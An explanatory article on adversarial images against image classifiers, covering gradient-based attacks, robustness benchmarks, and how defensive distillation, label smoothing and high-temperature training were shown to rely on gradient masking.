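# Modified ReLU layers, noisy training images and distilled student networks as defences against adversarial images

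## Adversarial images and how a defence is tested

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. The change is often too small for a person to notice. For example, a network may label a photograph a ship when it still plainly shows a horse. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first described the effect in 2013, and no defence has removed it since, even for the tiny images researchers use to test their ideas.

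Some defences clean an image before it reaches the network, and others try to detect tampering. Another group changes the network or the way it learns. A designer can replace the activation function, a simple operation that the network applies at every layer. The designer can also add random noise to the training images, or train a second "student" network on the output probabilities of a first "teacher" network. These measures take fairly little extra computation, and some of them looked very strong in their first tests. Better attacks then defeated several of them, so testing matters as much here as design.

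### From pixels to a predicted class

An image enters a classifier as a list of numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness), one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour image. The numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds constants called biases, and applies an activation function to every result. Without the activation function, the layers together would be equivalent to a single linear function. The usual choice is the ReLU, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values unchanged.

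The last layer produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

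Almost every experiment uses the same two collections of images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST consists of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, cat, horse and truck.

### Measuring a small change

An adversarial example is an input that is close to a correctly classified image but receives a different label. The attacker chooses the wrong label in advance in a targeted attack and accepts any wrong label in an untargeted one. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) set out the three distances commonly used to measure how close two images are. Suppose an attacker changes a grey image of four pixels from (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4) to (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4). The differences are 0, 0.3, −0.4 and 0.

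- The L0 distance is the number of pixels changed, here 2.
- The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, here $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.4^2}=0.5$.
- The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any one value, here 0.4.

An attacker limited by L0 can turn a few pixels from black to white, while one limited by L-infinity can change every pixel slightly. The usual L-infinity limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker can change each value by up to 8, about 3% of the range. None of the three distances (L0, L2 and L-infinity) matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge.

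*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that small changes to an image can fool a network because their effects add up over many inputs. If a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$, an attacker can shift the sum by $\varepsilon m n$ by raising each pixel with a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and lowering each pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with an average weight of only 0.01 and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the sum moves by almost 1, though each value moves by only about 3% of its range. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, because its expected effect on the sum is zero. A network can therefore cope well with random noise and still fail against a much fainter deliberate change.

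### Attacks that follow the gradient

To find the harmful direction in a real network, an attacker holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This gradient shows how much the loss would rise or fall if a given pixel were slightly brighter. Training uses a similar calculation, but it computes the gradient with respect to the weights and adjusts them to lower the loss.

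The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and a network with parameters $\theta$, the attacker computes

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

and so moves every pixel by the full allowance $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. On MNIST, with a generous $\varepsilon$ of 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

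Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is projection, which moves any pixel that a step has carried beyond the allowance back to the limit. The search usually begins at a random point within the allowance, and the attacker may repeat it from several such points. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better. Later tests showed that this was somewhat too hopeful, but PGD remains the standard benchmark attack.

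The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) makes large changes to a few pixels. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, who also proposed defensive distillation, designed it for the L0 distance. For each pair of pixels, the attacker uses gradients to estimate how much changing the pair would raise the target class's logit and how much it would lower the combined logits of the other classes. The attacker alters the pair with the largest product of these two effects, then repeats the calculation. The search ends when the network predicts the target class or the number of altered pixels passes a set limit.

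DeepFool is an untargeted attack for the L2 distance. It treats the network as linear, so that flat boundaries separate the classes, and calculates the shortest step across the nearest boundary. Because real networks are not linear, it takes that step, recalculates from the new position and repeats until the label changes. DeepFool tends to produce much smaller changes than FGSM, which was designed for speed.

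### What the attacker knows

All four methods need gradients, and computing them exactly requires the network's architecture and parameters. An attack that uses this knowledge is called a white-box attack. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters but can often manage without them, because an image that fools one network frequently fools another. The attacker trains a substitute network, using the target's outputs or similar data, makes adversarial examples against the substitute and submits them to the target. This transfer attack is usually weaker than a white-box attack. One CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 64% accuracy against transferred images but only 46% against a white-box attacker. Carlini and Wagner assume white-box access throughout, because substitutes are so easy to train that a defender cannot rely on keeping a network secret.

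An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces, is a harder test than a standard white-box attack. Even with full access, a standard attack may fail because of some peculiarity of the defence that an attacker who had studied it could overcome. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The defence combined predictions from several layers of a network, each computed on noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. It had appeared to keep 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity limit of 8/255, but adaptive attacks under the same limit cut that to 11%.

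The higher figure had resulted from gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker while adversarial examples still exist near the original images. Gradient masking produces falsely high test results and, as *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) puts it, "does not make a model secure".

### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

The usual score for a defence is its robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation limit. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists within the limit, but a failed attack may have missed one. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and adding further attacks can lower it but never raise it.

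A defence's measured robustness can depend heavily on the attack used to test it. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 defence had 51.31% robust accuracy under PGD with 50 steps, but 42.43% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, both at a limit of 8/255. Testing with PGD alone would have missed this drop of about nine percentage points, and even the AutoAttack figure may overstate the defence's true robustness.

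A lower bound requires proof, which a program called a verifier can provide for some networks by showing that no change within the limit alters the prediction for a given image. The share of images that pass is the certified accuracy. The true accuracy within the limit lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, which is why *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both. Proofs are much harder to obtain than attack results, and most defences are reported with attack results only.

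### Adversarial training

The defence that has held up best is to train the network on attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this with FGSM on MNIST, giving half the weight in the loss to the original images and half to attacked copies, which they regenerated as the network changed. The error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They also trained networks with random noise of the same maximum size, and those networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM images. This shows that such noise is a poor substitute for attacked images in training, but it does not rule out stronger noise or noise of other kinds.

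Mądry and colleagues gave the idea its standard form, a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

For the inner maximum, the attacker finds the permitted change $\delta$ that most raises the loss for a given image and label. The trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing parameters $\theta$ that keep the average of those worst-case losses low. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images against the current network and updates the weights on the attacked images. If PGD always found the true maximum, a low loss would guarantee robustness on the training images. PGD only approximates that maximum, so an adversarially trained network needs testing like any other.

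Adversarial training with a weak attack can leave a network vulnerable to stronger ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* includes a CIFAR-10 network trained against plain FGSM at 8/255 that classified 84.89% of unaltered images correctly but 0% under AutoAttack. This failure, in which a network learns to resist only FGSM's single large step, is known as catastrophic overfitting.

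Stronger attacks require more computation. Adversarial training commonly uses ten PGD steps, and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the computation for such a training iteration at nine times that of an ordinary one. New activation functions, noisy training images and student networks are appealing largely because they might avoid this extra computation.

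### AutoAttack, RobustBench and the current record

For years researchers chose the attacks used to evaluate their own defences, and the results often overstated how robust the defences were. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, removes most of that choice. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square, is a black-box attack that alters random square patches and keeps the alterations that help, so it needs no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

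RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Its organisers try to exclude defences that merely hinder gradient-based attacks. They acknowledge in *RobustBench* (2020) that designers could tailor new defences to a fixed test, and invite adaptive attacks from outsiders as a further check. A good AutoAttack score is therefore strong evidence of robustness for an ordinary adversarially trained network, but weaker evidence for an unusual design.

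*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a robust accuracy of 75.28% for the best network on the leaderboard at an L-infinity limit of 8/255. This network classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, against 99.5% for the best network without any defence, so its robustness comes with a loss of about six points in accuracy on these images. The newest of the 98 networks in this ranking dates from 2024, and a better one may exist outside it.

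That record combines adversarial training with a change to the activation functions. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the underlying network on 300 million synthetic images, and it reached about 74% by itself. MeanSparse then suppresses small variations in the values inside the finished network, which adds the last 1.5 percentage points.

A score of 100% is probably out of reach under this test. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from many training runs that robust accuracy should level off near 90%. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network, because some of the pictures no longer resembled their original class. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects to the 8/255 limit because simple detection programs can spot nearly all of AutoAttack's altered images, so few would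 succeed in practice. This objection is fair for systems that screen their inputs, but it is weaker when the purpose is to compare classifiers, which are tested on the same altered images without a detector.

Such comparisons should also account for network size, because many experiments with activation functions and student networks use a ResNet-18, which is far smaller than the record holder. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 trained with a fast form of adversarial training. In the same comparison, only a method that needed several times as much computation did better. A defence tested on a network of that size should therefore be compared with a figure a little over 50%.

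## Defensive distillation: training a student on softened outputs

Distillation began as a way to make networks smaller. A large network, or the average of several, usually classifies better than a small one but needs too much memory and time to run on a phone. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) proposed training the small network (the student) to reproduce the probabilities that the large one (the teacher) assigns to each class.

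Those probabilities hold more information than the label alone. A teacher might give one handwritten 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. The ratios show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, but numbers so close to zero have almost no effect on the student's loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the logits by a temperature $T$ before applying the softmax:

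$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With $T=1$ this is the ordinary softmax. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even without changing their order. Suppose a network sees a badly written 7 and produces logits of 10 for "7", 5 for "1" and 0 for "4", and ignore the other digits:

| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 0.9933 | 0.42 |
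| 1 | 5 | 0.0067 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.25 |

At $T=1$ the output is effectively just "7". At $T=20$ it also shows clearly that this 7 looks more like a 1 than a 4. Outputs like the second one are called soft labels when used as training targets, while a hard label puts all the probability on one class.

Hinton and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, where a large network made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images and a smaller one, trained in the usual way, made 146. When they trained the smaller network to also match the large one's soft labels at $T=20$, it made 74 errors. They also trained a student on images that included no 3s. After they corrected one bias that had made the student predict "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s only from the small probabilities of "3" in the soft labels of other digits.

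### From compression to defence

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept the training method and changed its purpose. Their teacher and student have the same architecture, so the student is no smaller, and the aim is to make it harder to attack. They called this defensive distillation. It has four steps:

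1. Train the teacher on the hard labels, with its softmax at temperature $T$.
2. Run the teacher on every training image, still at $T$, and record its output probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train the student on the same images with these soft labels, again at $T$.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the student to classify new images.

Hinton and colleagues got their best results by mixing some hard labels into the student's training, but defensive distillation trains the student only on soft ones. It takes roughly as much computation as two ordinary training runs, far less than adversarial training with a strong attack, and the finished classifier is as fast as an undefended one. Papernot and colleagues had decided in advance that the defence should leave the architecture nearly unchanged, keep its accuracy and speed, and work for altered images fairly close to the training data.

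### Why soft labels and a high temperature might help

With a hard label, the loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, so training pushes every other output towards zero. Part of Papernot and colleagues' argument for distillation is that this makes a network overconfident, for instance on an 8 that shares some of its shape with a 3. They expect soft labels, which constrain every output in proportion to its likelihood, to keep the network from fitting individual images too tightly.

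There is an awkward consequence, which they acknowledge. The student's loss on an image is the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities $F$ and its own, $F^d$, which splits into two terms:

$$H(F) + \mathrm{KL}(F \,\|\, F^d)$$

The entropy $H(F)$ does not depend on the student. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and is zero only when they are identical. A perfectly trained student would therefore match its teacher on every training image, so it is unclear why it would be more robust. Papernot and colleagues answer that real training only approximates the optimum and uses a finite number of images, and they rely on experiments to show that the student behaves better.

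Hinton's own analysis makes the difficulty sharper. For $N$ classes, with student logits $z_i$ and teacher logits $v_i$ that each average zero, the gradient of the loss at high temperatures is approximately

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} \approx \frac{z_i - v_i}{N T^2}$$

Training therefore pulls the student's logits towards the teacher's. Nothing in this expression favours a student that is less sensitive to its input than the teacher.

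The main argument for the defence is about temperature. Attacks such as JSMA use the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs, and small derivatives should make an attacker's work harder. For class $i$ and pixel $j$, the derivative that Papernot and colleagues obtain can be written as

$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{F_i}{T}\left(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j}-\sum_l F_l\,\frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x_j}\right)$$

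They conclude that, for fixed logits, raising $T$ shrinks each of these derivatives, because of the factor $1/T$ in front and because the softmax divides the logits by $T$.

That is true for high enough temperatures but not in general. If a pixel affects only the logit of the leading class, and raises it by one unit per unit of brightness, the derivative of the leading probability with respect to that pixel's brightness is $F(1-F)/T$. For the 7 in the table above, this is 0.0067 at $T=1$, 0.045 at $T=5$, 0.012 at $T=20$ and 0.0023 at $T=100$. When a network is nearly certain, the derivative is already very small at $T=1$, and softening the output initially increases it.

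The argument has a bigger gap at the fourth step of the procedure. The formula describes a network running at temperature $T$, but the student runs at temperature 1 when attacked, so the helpful factor $1/T$ is gone. Papernot and colleagues expected the smoothness to survive because changing the temperature does not change the weights or reorder the classes. In their view, training at a high temperature builds low sensitivity into the weights. They present this as an intuition that fits their experiments and write that "further formal analysis is needed". The derivation also holds the logits fixed, although training at a high temperature can change them.

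Papernot and colleagues also argue from learning theory that the student generalises well. A learning rule is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the resulting model's loss on any example. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had proved that if a stable rule also comes close to the lowest possible training loss as the data grow, its error on new data approaches the best that its class of models can achieve. Papernot and colleagues observe that, at a suitable temperature, teachers trained on two sets that differ in one item produce very similar soft labels. They treat this as stability and note that distillation minimises the training loss.

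They concede that they have not proved that a distilled network generalises better than an ordinary one, because the training problem is not convex and training may not find the optimum. The argument also has other gaps. Similar labels do not guarantee similar students, and at a very high temperature every entry in every label approaches $1/N$, so the labels become similar only because they lose information. More importantly, the theorem concerns new images from the same source as the training images. An attacker constructs images that this source might almost never produce, so a network can generalise well in the theorem's sense and still be easy to fool.

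### The original experiments

The case for the defence therefore depended on its test results. Papernot and colleagues trained one network for MNIST and a wider one for CIFAR-10. Each had four convolutional and two fully connected layers using ReLU. Without distillation, the networks correctly classified 99.51% of the MNIST test images and 80.95% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

The attack was JSMA. It set each chosen input value to a fixed high level and gave up after changing 112 values, on the grounds that people or detection software would notice anything larger. The limit allows changes to about 14% of the values in an MNIST image and under 4% of those in a CIFAR-10 image. For each network the attacker took 100 test images and tried to turn each into all nine wrong classes, which makes 900 targets. The table gives the share of targets reached:

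| Distillation temperature | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 87.89% | 95.89% |
| 1 | 92.78% | 91% |
| 2 | 87.67% | 82.23% |
| 5 | 67% | 24.67% |
| 10 | 47.56% | 6.78% |
| 20 | 18.23% | 1.34% |
| 30 | 13.23% | 1.44% |
| 40 | 9.34% | 0.45% |
| 50 | 6.23% | 1.45% |
| 100 | 5.11% | 0.45% |

At $T=100$ the attacker reached only 4 of the 900 targets on MNIST and 46 on CIFAR-10. The fluctuations on MNIST above $T=20$ amount to about nine targets and are probably noise. Copying a teacher was evidently not enough on its own, because at $T=1$, where the student learned from the teacher's unsoftened probabilities, it was about as easy to attack as an undefended network, and slightly easier on CIFAR-10.

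The gains level off at around $T=40$ on CIFAR-10. Papernot and colleagues attribute this to how soft the probabilities already are. The network's highest class probability averaged 0.72 at $T=1$, 0.14 at $T=20$ and 0.11 at $T=40$. This average cannot fall below 0.1 with ten classes, so a higher temperature could hardly soften the outputs further.

The defence had little effect on accuracy on unaltered images. At $T=20$, the MNIST student scored 99.05%, about half a point below the original network, and the CIFAR-10 student scored 81.39%, slightly above it. Across all the temperatures, accuracy changed by at most 1.37 points.

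Distillation greatly reduced the size of the gradients. Papernot and colleagues computed the average gradient size for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The average exceeded 0.001 for 4,763 images without distillation and for 172 with distillation at $T=100$. It was below $10^{-40}$ for 8 images without distillation and for 7,908 with it. They summarise this as a reduction by a factor of up to $10^{30}$ and interpret it as a sign that the network had become smoother.

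Numbers that small should have raised suspicion. The experiments used 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about $10^{-38}$ and soon rounds to zero. For most images, the attacker therefore received practically no gradient, which is also what happens under gradient masking.

Another of their measurements supports this. For CIFAR-10, they averaged the student's confidence over the test images, counting misclassified images as zero. This average rose from 71.85% at $T=1$ to 81.06% at $T=20$. Since the student at $T=20$ classified 81.39% of the images correctly, its average confidence on those must have been above 99%. By the formula $F(1-F)$, softmax outputs this close to 0 or 1 have tiny derivatives, even if the nearest adversarial example is no further away than before.

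To measure that distance, Papernot and colleagues defined robustness as the smallest change that alters the predicted class, averaged over images. They estimated it by the share of input values that JSMA had to change. This share rose from 1.55% to 13.79% on MNIST at $T=20$ (a 790% increase) and from 0.39% to 2.56% on CIFAR-10 at $T=50$ (a 556% increase). However, JSMA does not necessarily find the smallest change that exists. The MNIST figure is also about 108 of the 784 pixels, just short of the 112 at which the attack stopped, so it may reflect the stopping rule as much as the network.

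### Label smoothing, the cheaper substitute

If the benefit comes from soft labels, a defender could set them directly instead of training a teacher. This is label smoothing, which was originally introduced to improve the ordinary accuracy of an image classifier called Inception. For $K$ classes and a smoothing factor $\alpha$, the correct class receives $1-\alpha+\alpha/K$ and each of the others receives $\alpha/K$. With ten classes and $\alpha=0.1$, the correct class receives 0.91 and each of the others 0.01.

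Papernot and colleagues tried a nearly identical scheme on their MNIST network, with 0.9 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. JSMA still succeeded 86% of the time, compared with about 1% on the distilled network. They attributed the difference to information in a teacher's outputs about which classes are similar, which hand-written soft labels lack because they give every wrong class the same probability. But in their table, labels from a real teacher at $T=1$ did no better, with JSMA succeeding 91% of the time. This suggests that the temperature mattered more than the information about similar classes, although the comparison is slightly imperfect because a teacher's output on MNIST at $T=1$ is nearly a hard label.

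David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow found that label smoothing gave partial protection against FGSM. Papernot and colleagues suggested that smoothing might stop a one-step attack but not a more powerful iterative one. For some years, however, evidence suggested that it also helped against iterative attacks. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert, 2019) reported that several forms of smoothing improved robustness to attacks including FGSM, its iterative version and DeepFool, with no increase in training time.

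*Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tested an extreme setting, $\alpha=0.9$, which gave the correct class a target of 0.19 and each wrong class 0.09. A large CIFAR-10 network trained this way classified 94.74% of unaltered images correctly and 75.10% under PGD with the usual limit of 8/255. The same network trained with hard labels scored 0% under PGD. At face value, the 75.10% matched the best adversarially trained network on the RobustBench leaderboard, with only a one-line change to the labels.

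Their analysis shows what smoothing does to the network. Let $M_i$ be the gap between the correct class's logit and that of class $i$. The loss with smoothed labels is

$$\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{i} M_i + \log\Big(1+\sum_{i} e^{-M_i}\Big)$$

where both sums run over the wrong classes. With hard labels only the second term remains, and it rewards ever larger gaps. The first term penalises them. For $\alpha=0.9$ the loss is lowest when every gap equals $\ln(0.19/0.09)$, or about 0.75, and Fu and colleagues found logits between roughly −0.08 and 0.7, compared with −5 to 15 in an ordinary network. Heavy smoothing therefore leaves a network that barely prefers the right answer, while defensive distillation leaves one that is almost certain of it. Both can upset an attack that follows the gradient.

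The protection disappeared under better attacks at the same limit. One of the PGD variants in AutoAttack cut accuracy to 6.86%, and another attack, which restarts from twenty deliberately varied points, cut it to 0.15%. An adversarially trained network was only about two points less accurate under either attack than under ordinary PGD. In the most telling test, Fu and colleagues ran PGD against an ordinary network, using no gradients from the defended ones, and showed the resulting images to both defended networks. The adversarially trained network still classified 85% of them correctly, while the smoothed network classified 8% correctly. The smoothed network still had adversarial examples, and smoothing had only made them harder to find by following its gradients.

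Fu and colleagues still consider smoothing worth trying where a quick, low level of protection is enough. That seems too favourable, since an attacker can easily train an ordinary network and transfer adversarial images from it. Smoothing can also distort the evaluation of other defences. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) combined it with one-step adversarial training to deliberately produce gradient masking as a test case for attacks. Used in moderation, though, soft labels are still useful in adversarial training, as *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) notes. The teacher in that setting is often a robust network itself.

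### A high temperature without a teacher

Label smoothing uses soft labels without a high temperature. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) instead trained networks on hard labels at a high temperature, with no teacher, then tested and attacked them at temperature 1. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50's accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 was 0% when trained at $T=1$, 91.09% at $T=30$ and 94.29% at $T=100$. The $T=100$ network had 95.05% accuracy on unaltered images.

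So most of the apparent benefit of defensive distillation can arise without distillation. The result is also implausibly high as a measure of robustness, since it is well above the roughly 90% at which Bartoldson and colleagues expect progress to stop. The Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack treats the search for an adversarial example as an optimisation problem. Under this attack, the accuracy of the network trained at $T=100$ was only 37.32%. Xuan and colleagues also report that such networks do not resist targeted attacks.

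They trace the weakness to how untargeted PGD works. In an ordinary network, one wrong class usually lies closer than the rest, and the gradient leads towards it. Training at a high temperature places an image at nearly equal distances from all the wrong classes, so the gradient points towards all of them at once. The gradient is also very small. An attacker can avoid the conflicting directions by targeting a single wrong class.

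Naseem, Hu and colleagues (2026) extend defensive distillation in *E-SMAD*. They train a teacher at $T=20$ and then three students of the same shape, and average the students' logits to make a prediction. Each class has its own temperature. They always give the correct class the lowest one and randomly shuffle the others among the remaining classes for each student, hoping that the students will make different mistakes.

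With temperatures between 20 and 29, the ensemble of three students classified 91.83% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, slightly more than the teacher. Naseem and colleagues then attacked it with changes of up to 0.1 per value, about three times the usual limit. FGSM succeeded on 34.9% of the images that the ensemble had classified correctly, PGD on 88.7% and C&W on 100%. Against the teacher, the same attacks succeeded on 90.8%, 99.5% and 99.5%. Averaging contributed little, since PGD succeeded against the individual students 87.8% of the time. The temperature again accounted for most of the improvement, as FGSM had succeeded on 87.8% of images with temperatures between 2 and 11.

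The gap between two similar attacks suggests that gradient masking occurs here too. The basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM in small steps, succeeded only 40.5% of the time, less than half as often as PGD with the same limit, step size and number of steps. Unlike the basic iterative method, PGD usually starts from a random point near the image. If that small change doubles the success rate, the gradient at the image itself was probably unreliable for finding adversarial images.

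### The claim that attackers could not adapt

Papernot and colleagues had tested only one attack, and they said their defence might still be vulnerable to others, including FGSM. They were more confident that it would withstand attackers who knew about it. They argued that existing attacks were approximately optimal against any network, so knowing about the distillation would not help an attacker ("it is not clear how he could exploit this"), and they expected no arms race to follow.

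The argument relies too heavily on JSMA, an attack that never reconsiders the pixels it has chosen, is not guaranteed to find an adversarial example where one exists, and gets little information from gradients close to zero. An attacker who knew the training temperature could also divide the student's logits by it before computing gradients, which would undo the fourth step of the procedure. Papernot and colleagues presented the defence at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2016. Later that year, Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke it in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, using a version of JSMA that divided the logits in this way.

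## How attacks defeated defensively distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner repaired JSMA by dividing the student's logits by the training temperature, which works because training at a high temperature makes a network's logits larger. During training, the softmax receives each logit divided by $T$, so the network must produce logits $T$ times further apart than usual to reach a given level of confidence, and the loss does not penalise this. Carlini and Wagner checked this on MNIST by adding up the absolute values of the ten logits for each image. The total averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a student trained at $T=100$, about 83 times as much. When the defender resets the temperature to 1, the logits keep their size, so the softmax receives far larger numbers than it did in training.

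### How the gradient rounds to zero

Suppose there are only two classes, and let $M$ be the gap between the correct class's logit and the wrong one's. The loss is $\ln(1+e^{-M})$, and its derivative with respect to pixel $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j} = -\frac{1}{1+e^{M}}\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial x_j}$$

For an ordinary network with a gap of 5, the fraction is 0.0067, which is small but usable. A student trained at $T=100$ might have a gap of 500 on the same image, which makes the fraction about $7\times10^{-218}$. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about $1.4\times10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero, as it does for any gap above about 104. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic a tiny gradient would work as well as a large one. When the gradient is stored as zero, however, its sign is also zero, and the attacks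 leave the pixels unchanged.

If the attacker divides the logits by $T$ first, the derivative becomes

$$-\frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{M/T}}\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial x_j}$$

With $M=500$ and $T=100$, the middle factor is again 0.0067. The student's logits respond about 100 times more strongly to each pixel than an ordinary network's, which cancels the $1/T$, so the attacker recovers the gradient of an ordinary network with a gap of 5. Dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so any image that fools the rescaled network also fools the deployed one.

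Larger logits alone add no robustness. Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that multiplying an ordinary network's logits by a constant can make its cross-entropy gradient vanish, even though its decisions and adversarial examples stay the same. This is the simplest form of gradient masking. Distillation also changes the weights in other ways, so it could still have moved the adversarial examples further from the original images, and testing this required attacks that work on the student.

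### Repairing the original attack

The original JSMA uses derivatives of the logits, which do not vanish. Papernot and colleagues told Carlini and Wagner that they had used the softmax outputs instead when they attacked distilled networks, so their attack ran into the rounding problem.

The logit version also fails, but for a different reason. It gives equal weight to changes in every logit, although raising a logit from −100 to −90 leaves that class's probability practically zero, while lowering the leading logit from 10 to 0 can change the prediction. JSMA may therefore reject a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 because it also raises the logit of a class with almost no chance of being predicted by 15. Carlini and Wagner argue that distillation magnifies this weakness by enlarging the logits. Larger logits alone cannot explain the failure, because multiplying every logit by 100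 would not change which pixels JSMA selects. Distillation must also have changed how the logits vary relative to one another.

Their modified attack takes derivatives of the softmax outputs after dividing the logits by $T$. It also replaces JSMA's product of two effects with a difference, and it changes one pixel at a time instead of a pair, which is hundreds of times cheaper. With $\hat F$ for the rescaled probabilities and $t$ for the target class, it picks the pixel $p$ with the largest value of

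$$2\,\frac{\partial \hat F_t}{\partial x_p}-\sum_{j}\frac{\partial \hat F_j}{\partial x_p}$$

The sum is always zero because the probabilities add up to 1 however the pixel changes. The rule therefore amounts to choosing the pixel that most raises the target's probability.

On a distilled MNIST network with $T=100$ and 99.1% accuracy, this attack reached its target 96.4% of the time and changed 36.4 of the 784 pixels on average. The original attack succeeded 0.45% of the time at that temperature. Against an ordinary network, the modified attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. The distilled network was therefore, if anything, easier to fool, though Carlini and Wagner warn that the comparison is not entirely fair because they tuned the attack to distilled networks. They also confirmed that the attack worked at other temperatures between 1 and 100.

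### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Even the repaired JSMA need not find the smallest change. In August 2016 Carlini and Wagner followed it with three attacks designed to find much smaller ones, one for each of the L0, L2 and L-infinity distances. The L2 attack is the basis of the other two. For an image $x$ and target class $t$, it solves

$$\min_{w}\;\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,f(x'),\qquad x'=\tfrac12\big(\tanh(w)+1\big)$$

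$$f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the logit of class $i$.

- The term $\|x'-x\|_2^2$ is the squared L2 distance from the original image, which the attacker wants to keep small.
- The function $f$ measures how far the target's logit trails the highest of the others. If the target has a logit of 0 and the leading class has 500, $f$ is 500. It reaches zero when the target draws level.
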